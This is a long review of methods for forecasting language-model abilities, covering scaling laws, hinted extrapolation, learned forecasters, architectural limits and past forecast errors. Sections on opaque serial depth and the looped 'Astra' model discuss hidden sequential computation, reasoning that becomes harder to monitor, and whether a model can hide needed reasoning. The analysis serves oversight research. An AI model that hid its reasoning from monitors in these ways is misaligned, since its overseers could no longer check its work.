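OpenAI's method needs small models that sometimes succeed. In 2024, Hu and co-authors extended it to much weaker models by letting them attempt each problem until they got it right. A success rate of one in 100,000 looks like zero on an ordinary test, but it can be measured with enough attempts. The team predicted the coding performance of a 2.4-billion-parameter model before training it, with a deviation of 0.05%. The number of attempts needed rises as the success rate falls, and for the hardest problems it becomes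 impractical.

Ruan and co-authors (2024) derived observational scaling laws from the published scores of many model families, without training new models. Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, so a few underlying numbers can summarise most of a model's results. Ruan and co-authors related these numbers to training computation within each family, and then to performance on harder tasks. This gives a forecaster many more data points than one company's models would, but the method still requires some models that have begun to succeed at the harder task.

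Snell and colleagues tried to forecast abilities that none of the available models had. They found that fine-tuning (further training on examples of a task) makes the ability appear in weaker models, and that more examples shift the threshold further. They modelled the shift as

$$E(D)=k\,(\ln D)^{q}+c$$

where E is the pretraining loss at which the ability appears, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, q and c are fitted. To forecast when a model will succeed without fine-tuning, they reduce D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

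They fitted the formula to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model and tested it on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four benchmarks, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 nats of the true one. They then removed the strongest checkpoints to see how early the method would have worked. On MMLU, the earliest successful forecast used models trained with 4.3 times less computation than the first model to succeed at the task. The figure was 3.9 times for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 2.3 times for a grammar test, and 1.9 times for CommonsenseQA. The GSM8K figure is somewhat too favorable, because one forecast that used stronger checkpoints narrowly failed.

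Snell and colleagues also made a forecast that nobody has been able to check. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of a set of hard programming problems. They predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion), which they equate with a loss about 0.15 nats lower than that model's. By that conversion, the 0.1-nat error they allowed themselves amounts to nearly a threefold difference in model size, which is large compared with a lead of two to four times the computation.

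### Tasks without a dependable trend

Performance on many tasks does not follow a simple trend that can be extended from small models to large ones. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and co-authors. They found a close straight-line relationship between accuracy and a simple transformation of the loss for 18 tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, performance worsened as models grew, improved and then declined, jumped, varied too much to show a pattern, or showed no trend.

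Accuracy on the same task can follow different trends in different experiments. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose and fell irregularly in the models that Gadre and co-authors trained but followed a clean trend in another team's. The two teams' setups differed in several ways, including the number of answer options. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to show no trend in the second team's models, but only because the models' losses covered too narrow a range. Lourie and colleagues also found that measuring loss on program code instead of web text could change which of two training datasets looked better.

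The 39% figure therefore describes one set of models and one type of curve. A more flexible curve might fit more tasks. But a curve can fit the models already tested and still fail to predict how a larger one performs, so the share of successful forecasts could be lower than 39%.

Multiple-choice scores are especially hard to forecast. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains why by tracing each step in the calculation of a score, across five model families and twelve benchmarks. The calculation starts with the probability that a model assigns to the right answer among all possible text. It then divides this by the total probability of the listed options, and marks the question right if the correct option has the highest probability.

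On ARC-Challenge, the first quantity rose steadily with training computation, with a correlation above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. After the division, only about 40% of questions had a correlation that high, and marking answers right or wrong weakened the relationship further. The other benchmarks showed the same pattern.

Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast from small models because the probabilities of the wrong options also change as models grow. For example, the probability of the right answer may rise from 0.2% to 4% while that of a wrong answer rises from 0.1% to 6%, so the larger model favors the wrong answer where the smaller one favored the right one. To forecast the score, we would have to predict the probability of every option.

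The Brier score has the same problem, because it also depends on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong options. It had smoothed the LaMDA curves in the earlier paper, so a smooth curve is not necessarily predictable. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting scaling laws to the probabilities of the wrong options as well. Gadre and co-authors found that averaging over dozens of benchmarks gives clearer trends, but a forecast of the average does not predict any particular ability.

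### Hinted scaling laws

In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (November 2026), van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues proposed a way to get useful scores from models that fail a test completely. They gave the models hints, measured how much help each model needed, and extrapolated to a model that needs none. They used three kinds of hint, each with an adjustable level H, where H = 0 is the original test.

| Kind of hint | What the model receives | What H measures |
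|---|---|---|
| Truncation | The beginning of a worked solution | The share of the solution shown |
| Masking | A worked solution with random words hidden | The share of words left visible |
| Logit mixing | A stronger model's help in choosing each token | The weight given to the stronger model |

For truncation, van Adrichem and colleagues reworded the solutions so they didn't give away the final answer. Logit mixing uses the scores, called logits, that a model assigns to every possible next token before converting them to probabilities. It multiplies the stronger model's logits by H, adds them to the weaker model's and picks a token from the result. Both models then continue from that token. The stronger model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the full solution in its prompt.

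The main experiment used Delphi, a family of models that share one training recipe and were trained with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOPs. Without hints, the models trained with less than 10²² FLOPs solved only 0.5 to 2% of GSM8K problems. When shown half the words of the solution, every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs scored above 7%. Accuracy rose smoothly with the hint level, and larger models generally remained more accurate than smaller ones.

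More help and more computation had similar effects, so a single formula could cover both:

$$\text{Accuracy}(C,H)=\max\bigl(F,\;L+(A-L)\,\sigma(\beta_1 C+\beta_2 H+\beta_3)\bigr)$$

C is the base-ten logarithm of the training computation. σ is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A is the highest accuracy the curve can reach and L is the lowest. The floor F lets accuracy stay flat until the ability begins to appear. The ratio of β₂ to β₁ determines how much computation one unit of hint can replace.

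For example, suppose a model trained with 10¹⁹ FLOPs needs a hint level of 1.2 to get half the problems right, and one trained with 10²⁰ FLOPs needs 0.8. Ten times as much computation then lowers the hint level needed by 0.4. A model trained with 10²¹ FLOPs should need 0.4, and one trained with 10²² FLOPs should get half the problems right without hints. This extrapolation can be made even if the two small models can't solve any of the problems without hints.

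Using logit mixing, van Adrichem and colleagues fitted the formula to models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOPs and forecast the GSM8K score of the model trained with 10²³. The forecast was within 3 percentage points of the actual score of 25.9%. A standard curve fitted to the same models without hints gave a forecast 13 points too low. Adding models trained with up to 10²² FLOPs, a tenth of the large model's training compute, reduced that error only to 12 points.

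The result held across nine fits that used different numbers of small models, with an average error of 3.3 points. The largest error, 6.6 points, came from models with at most 0.03% of the target's computation. With only one seed at each size instead of several, the average error rose to 10.2 points.

Truncation and masking don't need a stronger model, so van Adrichem and colleagues could also test them on released model families such as Qwen and Gemma. The benchmarks were the AIME mathematics competition and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many subjects. Across all families and benchmarks, the median error of the hinted forecasts was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for the standard method. In the most extreme case, the standard curve predicted nearly 100% on AIME for a Qwen model that scored 12%, while the hinted forecast was off by 3 points.

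That comparison shows the standard method at its worst, because scores near zero barely constrain where a fitted curve will rise. But hints also beat two other ways of making a test easier: counting a problem as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, and randomly giving the model the correct answer.

The separate hints were less reliable than these averages suggest. On Delphi, masking produced forecasts that were much too low and truncation produced ones that were much too high, so averaging the two cancelled some of the error. Nobody has explained why the errors should cancel for other tasks. Very weak models also can't make much use of a written solution. Delphi models below 10²² FLOPs scored at most 12% with truncation, even when the prompt contained the entire solution. Logit mixing works better for such models, but it needs a strong teacher with the same vocabulary. For the released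 families, van Adrichem and colleagues used the largest model in each fit as the teacher, and the forecasts were poor.

Two further limits matter for forecasting dangerous abilities. The main results leave out cases in which every model in a family scored zero without hints, so they provide little evidence about false alarms, in which the method predicts an ability that never arrives. Every hint also depends on a known solution or on a teacher that can already do the task, so forecasters could not use hints to predict when a model will do something that no person or existing model can.

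### Forecasts from part of a run and from public models

A developer who has started training a large model can use its early scores to predict later ones. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small network, NeuNeu, to do this. NeuNeu learned from 144 public training runs, each scored on 66 tasks. For a new run, it takes the accuracies from the first 20% of training and the probabilities the model assigns to 256,000 tokens of text, and predicts the accuracies for the rest of training.

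NeuNeu's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard curve that converts loss into accuracy, even though the curve was given the model's true future losses. NeuNeu's 80% ranges contained 77.6% of results, close to their stated confidence. In Hu and colleagues' test of predicting which of two runs would finish with the better score, NeuNeu was right 76.6% of the time and the standard curve 63.7%.

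An error of two points is less impressive on a test where scores barely change. On MMLU, NeuNeu's error was 2.0 points, while always guessing the average score from the training runs gave an error of 3.9. All 66 tasks are multiple choice, so it is unclear how well NeuNeu would forecast the ability to write a proof or a program.

Patel and colleagues also forecast a model's accuracy later in the same training run, using the measures they had built from models' predictions on worked solutions. These measures follow power laws during training. Extrapolating these trends over an 18-fold increase in computation gave about half the error of the existing alternatives.

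In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimate how high a score a developer can expect from a given pretraining budget with the best current post-training. They collected results for about 7,000 models and fitted a sigmoid that 98% of the models at each budget should fall below. At 10²⁴ FLOPs, this boundary is 83% on an instruction-following test, 54% on hard competition mathematics and 42% on graduate-level science questions.

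To test the method, they fitted the boundary to models from one period and checked it on models from the next. The average error was 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a boundary that did not depend on computation. These errors measure the gap between the intended and actual share of models below the boundary, not the accuracy of a predicted score. If 95.8% of new models fall below the boundary instead of the intended 98%, the error is 2.2 points, but about twice as many models as intended have scored above it.

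The boundary was stable for four of the six tests. In mathematics it kept moving upwards, so a forecast from old models would have been too low. Zhang and colleagues compared only budgets that appeared in both periods, so they tested whether the boundary lasts over time but not whether it extends to models larger than any yet trained.

### A new architecture in the large model

All these methods forecast a score on a specific test, so they can't predict an ability that nobody has thought to measure. They also require the new model to be similar in some way to existing ones, and a change of architecture can remove that similarity.

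| Method | What it needs besides a test | What a new architecture requires |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Small models that occasionally succeed | New small models |
| Observational scaling laws | Published scores from many families | Scores from a few models of the new design |
| Fine-tuning | Training examples and many checkpoints | New checkpoints, and probably a new fit |
| Hints | A family of models, and solutions or a teacher | New small models |
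| NeuNeu | Accuracies from the start of the run | The start of the new run |
| Prescriptive scaling | Scores from thousands of models | A new boundary, once enough models exist |

Training a new family of small models is often affordable. Thirty models at 10²⁰ FLOPs each would use 3% as much compute as one model at 10²³. But the developer also has to find good training settings for the new design, which is hardest at small sizes. In their 2026 paper on small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues could not find a scaling law when they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, and they needed 256 to find an accurate one. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A new architecture can therefore look worse than an established one only because nobody has tuned it as well.

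Even with careful tuning, a comparison between two designs becomes unreliable far beyond the sizes tested. In Lourie and colleagues' comparison of normalisation layers, the fitted curves crossed only when the two designs were allowed to have different irreducible losses. In that case, normalising before each block eventually lost its advantage. The results from small models were not enough to determine whether the irreducible losses differed.

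A forecaster could reuse old small models for a new architecture, instead of training new ones, if a given loss still implied the same abilities. Snell and colleagues' method depends on this, because it forecasts the loss at which an ability appears. They tested only transformers and caution that a model with a substantially different architecture may not have the same abilities at the same loss.

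Observational scaling laws have a similar problem if a new design changes how abilities correlate. For example, a forecaster who judged the 7-billion-parameter Olmo hybrid by its exam scores after pretraining would have overestimated its programming ability.

Hu and colleagues tested a change of architecture by applying NeuNeu, which they had trained only on transformers, to Olmo Hybrid and the Pythia models. On these runs, the standard curves had about four times as much error as on new seeds of familiar models, while NeuNeu remained the most accurate method. The Pythia models are transformers with different sizes and training data, so architecture was not the only change. NeuNeu also needed the first fifth of the hybrid's scores, so it could not have made the forecast before training started, and those scores would already reflect many effects of the new design.

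None of these tests involved state tracking, where theory predicts the largest difference between the designs. Hints could be misleading for such a task. Suppose a transformer has to follow 128 swaps, and the hint shows the arrangement after the first 96. The model may manage the remaining 32. With this success in the data, the fitted formula would imply that more computation can eventually replace the hint, because its predicted accuracy always rises with C when β₁ is positive. The proofs about fixed depth give good reason to doubt that forecast if the developer spent the extra computation on data and width but added no layers.

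A forecaster could make the opposite error when the large model is a hybrid. Small transformers might need so many hints to follow the swaps that the formula would put success without hints far beyond any realistic budget, yet the four-layer Olmo hybrid followed all 128 swaps without any. To check for both errors, a forecaster could run the hinted test on small models of each design and compare how quickly the need for hints falls as the models grow.

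## What happened when limits were lifted in deployed systems

Companies sometimes release a model without a limit that held back its predecessors. Forecasters can treat such a release as a natural experiment by comparing what researchers expected with what the model does. This comparison is much less controlled than an ablation, because the company usually changes the data and training at the same time and often keeps the architecture secret.

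### Written steps and reasoning models

In 2021 Nye and colleagues, mostly at Google, argued that language models did badly at long calculations because of their fixed depth. They trained models to write intermediate results on a "scratchpad" before answering, and the models became much better at adding long numbers and working out what short programs do. The theorems on chain of thought from 2023 and 2024 implied that writing out steps should help most when the steps depend on one another.

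The clearest evidence comes from comparisons in which the model's parameters stayed the same. In 2022 Google researchers reported that PaLM solved 18% of GSM8K problems when it answered directly and 57% when the examples in its prompt included written reasoning steps. In 2024 Sprague and co-authors compared prompting with and without such steps across 14 models and 20 datasets. The steps helped a lot with mathematics and symbolic puzzles and very little with most other tasks. On MMLU, nearly all of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response.

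OpenAI then trained a model, o1, specifically to reason in writing. According to its September 2024 announcement, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on that year's AIME and o1 solved 74%. On competitive programming problems, GPT-4o had a rating of 808 and o1 had a rating of 1,673. Human raters preferred an early version of o1 to GPT-4o for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not for some writing tasks, which roughly matches where theory predicted the largest gains.

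The written steps can't account for all of o1's improvement, because reinforcement learning also changed its parameters. For R1-Zero, released in January 2025, DeepSeek started from a finished pretrained model, kept its architecture and added only reinforcement learning. The AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71%, so neither a new architecture nor more pretraining caused the gain. But the model's answers also became much longer during this training, so its skill and the number of steps it wrote increased together. The theorems gave no reason to expect that rewarding correct answers would be enough to teach a model to use the extra steps.

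A model may also fail to use something it has written down. Mozer and colleagues describe a guessing game in which Gemini 3, in its thinking mode, chose the number 42 in its written reasoning. When the player guessed 42, the model replied that the number was lower, even though its choice was still in its input. This is a single anecdote, and developers may have trained other models on this game.

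### Planning without written steps

Researchers can also do the reverse experiment, taking away the written steps and testing what a model can still do. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) did this with a route-finding puzzle. Several branches of equal length lead from a starting point, and the model has to name the first point on the branch that ends at a given target. All the branches look alike near the start, so the model has to trace the links, and longer branches take more steps. The paper used a generous standard, counting a length as solved if the model did detectably better than guessing for at least one number of branches.

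| Model | Preparation | Most steps solved |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 8 layers and 1.6 million parameters | Trained from scratch on one length | 3 |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o | Fine-tuned on one length | 5 |
| The best fine-tuned models | Fine-tuned on 5 steps, tested on longer branches | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off | A few examples in the prompt | 7 |
| Models that write out their steps | Trained on written solutions | 20, the most tried |

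Depth doesn't explain these results. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers, eight times as many as the small transformer, yet it learned only two more steps. Adding layers to the small transformer didn't help. Even if each layer handled only one link, its original eight layers should have been enough for more than three steps.

The main obstacle seems to be training. Models fine-tuned on six, seven or eight steps never beat guessing, while models fine-tuned on five steps could go on to solve eight. Xu and colleagues also cite Saparov and co-authors, who got small transformers to trace at least 15 steps by mixing short problems with long ones. Without short problems to build on, a model gets no useful signal until it happens to carry out the whole method correctly. The architecture can express the ability, but training doesn't produce it. A forecast based on the number of layers would have been much too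 high for these models, and a developer could overturn a forecast based on the measured ceiling just by changing the mix of training problems.

### Depth and the looped layers in Astra

Layers are an awkward unit for comparing designs, since one architecture's layer may do much more than another's. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, propose counting simple operations instead. A model's opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations that doesn't pass through something readable, such as a written token. By this measure, a transformer that writes out its reasoning is no deeper after 10,000 tokens than after one. Their upper bound for Google's Gemma 3 is 4,490 for the version with 1 billion parameters and only 2.6 times as high, at 11,662, for the version with 27 billion.

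Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a more specific rule for which outputs count as readable and an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

$$\text{depth}\approx L\,\bigl(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil+\lceil\log_2 S\rceil+17\bigr)$$

L is the number of layers, d is how many numbers represent each token, and S is the number of tokens in the input. The logarithms appear because adding up n numbers in pairs takes about log₂ n rounds. With 60 layers, 8,192 numbers per token and an input of 131,072 tokens, the depth is 60 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 5,160. Doubling the number of layers would double the depth, but doubling d would raise it only to 5,400.

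Depth has grown slowly in practice. Sheffield and colleagues found no open model that reasons in text and has a depth above 17,000, and they attribute most of the recent growth in sequential computation to longer written reasoning. If an architecture fed its internal state back in instead of text, a thousand of these hidden steps would multiply the depth by about a thousand.

OpenAI took a small step in this direction with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future …* that part of the network is looped, so a block of layers processes its own output several times before the model writes anything. OpenAI's Pachocki said the company had limited the looping to keep the written reasoning legible, and that the depth of its current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues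 think Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the OpenAI models just before it.

Six months earlier, Brown-Cohen and colleagues had predicted that recurrence would let models do more sequential reasoning without writing it down. Astra fits that prediction. OpenAI says in its release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model solves problems with fewer written steps than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its written reasoning is harder to monitor. Outside users then wrote new questions that require several facts in sequence and told both models to answer immediately. Astra could handle chains of about four or five facts, and Sol two or three. On a test of sequential arithmetic with no written work, Astra completed about four times as many steps as Sol and seven times as many as GPT-4.

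The size of the improvement is harder to explain, because a model with at most twice GPT-4's depth did seven times as many steps. GPT-4 may never have learned to use most of its depth, like the models in the route-finding puzzle. Besides adding depth, looping may also help by giving the model another chance to look up facts stored in its early layers. An ordinary transformer can't go back to those layers if the need for a fact only arises in a later one.

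OpenAI attributes the decline in monitorability to Astra's ability to solve problems in fewer steps and its greater control over what it writes on simple tasks. Pachocki expects monitoring to become harder for reasons that don't depend on architecture. Nobody outside OpenAI can test these explanations, since the company also changed Astra's pretraining and reinforcement learning. Comparing two versions of Astra that differ only in whether they use looping would resolve much of the uncertainty.

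More hidden computation doesn't always improve answers. *Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied smaller models that reason through a preset number of internal steps. The early steps produced candidate answers, but later ones mostly rearranged them and sometimes weakened the correct one. Stopping at a suitable point raised accuracy by up to 7.2 percentage points on arithmetic tests and saved up to 29% of the hidden computation, without retraining.

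### Longer context windows

The context window is the number of tokens a model can take in at once. It grew from 2,048 tokens in GPT-3 in 2020 to a million in Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro by early 2024. Attention can in principle reach any earlier token, so the old limit came mostly from the computation that long inputs require and from training on short texts. That was a good theoretical reason to expect longer windows to improve recall, but a much weaker reason to expect models to combine what they recalled.

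At first, models couldn't reliably recall information from long inputs. In 2023 Nelson Liu and co-authors found that models used information at the beginning or end of a long input much better than information in the middle. The 2025 test NoLiMa used questions that shared few words with the relevant passage. At 32,000 tokens, most of the models tested scored less than half what they had scored on short texts, although their context windows were at least 128,000 tokens long.

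Google reported that Gemini 1.5 could translate Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, when researchers put a grammar book, a word list and some example sentences into the prompt. It translated about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Without the material, the same model could hardly translate at all, so neither new parameters nor new training can explain the difference. Aycock and co-authors later found that, although the whole book fits in the context window, models get nearly all the benefit from its translated examples rather than its explanations of grammar.

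Recent models have nearly closed the gap on simple recall. In a test by OpenAI, a long conversation contains eight nearly identical requests, and the model has to reproduce its reply to a particular one. On conversations of 512,000 to a million tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8% and Astra 96.3%. Both models' context windows could hold the whole conversation, so the improvement came from better use of the window, though OpenAI doesn't say which change produced it. The test doesn't require following a sequence of updates, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can track state over a million tokens.

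### Memory and learning after deployment

A language model's parameters normally stay fixed once a company deploys it, so it can't carry what it works out in one conversation into the next unless another system stores it. In October 2025, *A Definition of AGI* by Hendrycks and co-authors scored models on ten kinds of human cognitive ability. GPT-5 got more than half of the points but none for storing long-term memories. The paper calls this missing ability perhaps the most important bottleneck and describes long context windows as a workaround that won't scale to tasks needing days or weeks of accumulated experience.

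In June 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had made the bolder prediction that models would suddenly become much more valuable once they could learn on the job, partly because many copies could pool what each had learned. He argued that models were hard to use as employees because they couldn't do this, but he didn't give a test that would show when they could.

So far, companies have mostly given models better notes rather than the ability to learn. In OpenAI's coding tool, Astra can keep notes from one context window to the next and search earlier windows for details the notes left out. Previous models had to compress a long session into a summary, which could lose the reason an earlier attempt had failed.

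The best measurement of what such retention adds comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments whose rules a model has to discover as it acts. The software developer Simon Willison points out that Astra scored 62.7% on the benchmark's default setup and 99.9% on one that preserves its reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The model's parameters were the same, so the 37-point difference came from the setup. Preserving reasoning and condensing conversations also lowered the cost from $26,000 to $19,000, presumably because Astra didn't have to work out the same things repeatedly. We can't tell how much each of the two changes contributed.

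This result partly supports Hendrycks and co-authors, because removing a memory limit brought a large gain, but the gain came from the kind of workaround they considered inadequate. By early 2026, agents whose parameters had not changed had also completed some precisely specified software projects that would take a person weeks or months, such as writing a compiler. We don't yet know whether models that truly learn on the job would improve as suddenly as Patel expected.

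### Claims that an architecture would never succeed

Some researchers have gone further and predicted that language models would never acquire a certain ability. In a January 2022 podcast interview, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that a model trained on text would never learn that pushing a table also moves an object on it, because no text explains anything so obvious. He said that not even a "GPT-5000" would learn it. Language models were answering such questions correctly within about a year. LeCun's argument was about training data, and he underestimated how much a model can infer from descriptions of related events.

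LeCun's argument in a talk in March 2023 was closer to architecture. Language models produce one token at a time, and if each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n tokens is right with probability

$$P(\text{correct})=(1-e)^n$$

Reasoning models now routinely write correct answers of 20,000 tokens, while still producing one token at a time. LeCun had concluded that such models were "doomed" without a major redesign because their errors would compound. With an error rate of one in 10,000 tokens, an answer of that length would be right only 14% of the time. This calculation assumes that every mistake is final, but a model can correct mistakes it has already written, and reinforcement learning rewards it for doing so.

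LeCun also said that these models could not be made factual, and that part of the argument has held up better. They still make false statements, though the rate on one of OpenAI's internal hallucination tests fell from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 4.2% for Astra.

The narrower claims about fixed depth also still stand. Nothing known about Astra contradicts the argument by Mozer and colleagues that looping only postpones the limit on state tracking. Astra did worse on the questions with several linked facts as the chains grew longer. OpenAI also reports that Astra still appears to struggle to hide the reasoning it needs for complex tasks, as one would expect if it has to write out long sequential work. These claims are safer than LeCun's because they specify the kind of computation and exclude written steps. They are also less useful for predicting what a finished product will do, since its developer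 can let it write out those steps.

### Forecasts that leave architecture out

Most forecasters extend a trend in test scores or ask experts, rather than analysing architectures. One popular trend is METR's time horizon, the length of software task, measured by how long it would take a human expert, that a model can complete about half the time. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra forecast that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance of staying below about 40. The best measured figure was then about five hours, and extending the long-run trend gave slightly under 20 hours by year-end.

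By early March, Cotra had given up on that forecast. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, only two and a half months after the previous leader's release. That was still below 24 hours, and the estimate was very uncertain (5.3 to 66 hours) because the test had few tasks that long. But ten more months would bring 12 hours to about 32 at the old rate of one doubling roughly every seven months, and to several hundred at the recent rate. Cotra's new guess was over 100 hours.

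Many forecasters underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have strong records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

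The largest forecasting error was about new mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate of when AI would solve an open problem of the stature of a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of those problems in September 2026, according to Todd, who had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people who foresaw such progress. He made his forecast in July 2025, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

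Todd blames part of the error on uncertainty in early 2025 about whether a faster trend that began in 2024 would last. That trend began at about the time reasoning models arrived, and there was a theoretical reason to think that written steps had removed a real limit. A forecaster who knew this might have put more weight on the faster trend. But knowing which limit had gone didn't show how fast scores would rise. Todd had already listed reinforcement learning and extra computation at the time of answering among the main drivers of progress, and the forecasts were still too low.

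Detailed models of AI progress can also underestimate its speed. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) compare their August forecasts with METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is making progress. They infer from the estimate that AI is speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The inference is shaky because METR considered overall rates from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace plausible and only guessed at AI's share. Still, the group now expects much faster progress than it did in August.

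A forecast that underestimates benchmark performance can still overestimate performance in practical work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths inferred from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI's and Google's own staff use AI. For tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, the benchmark-based lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the strongest models in early September, Naam infers a task length of 26.7 hours from benchmarks, 133 times the central estimate of 12 minutes from OpenAI's data.

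Todd and Naam disagree even about *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Todd, judging the overall pace of progress, considers it one of the most accurate predictions and says events moved 70 to 90% as fast as it described. Naam, judging how reliably models complete research tasks inside companies, says the task lengths it implied were over 100 times too long.

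Naam's comparison also has weaknesses. The benchmark figures are converted from a general capability index, not measured directly by testing those models on long tasks. Internal requests are also vaguer than benchmark tasks, and some may be impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If a quarter of the requests of a certain length are impossible, no model can reach the 80% threshold at that length.
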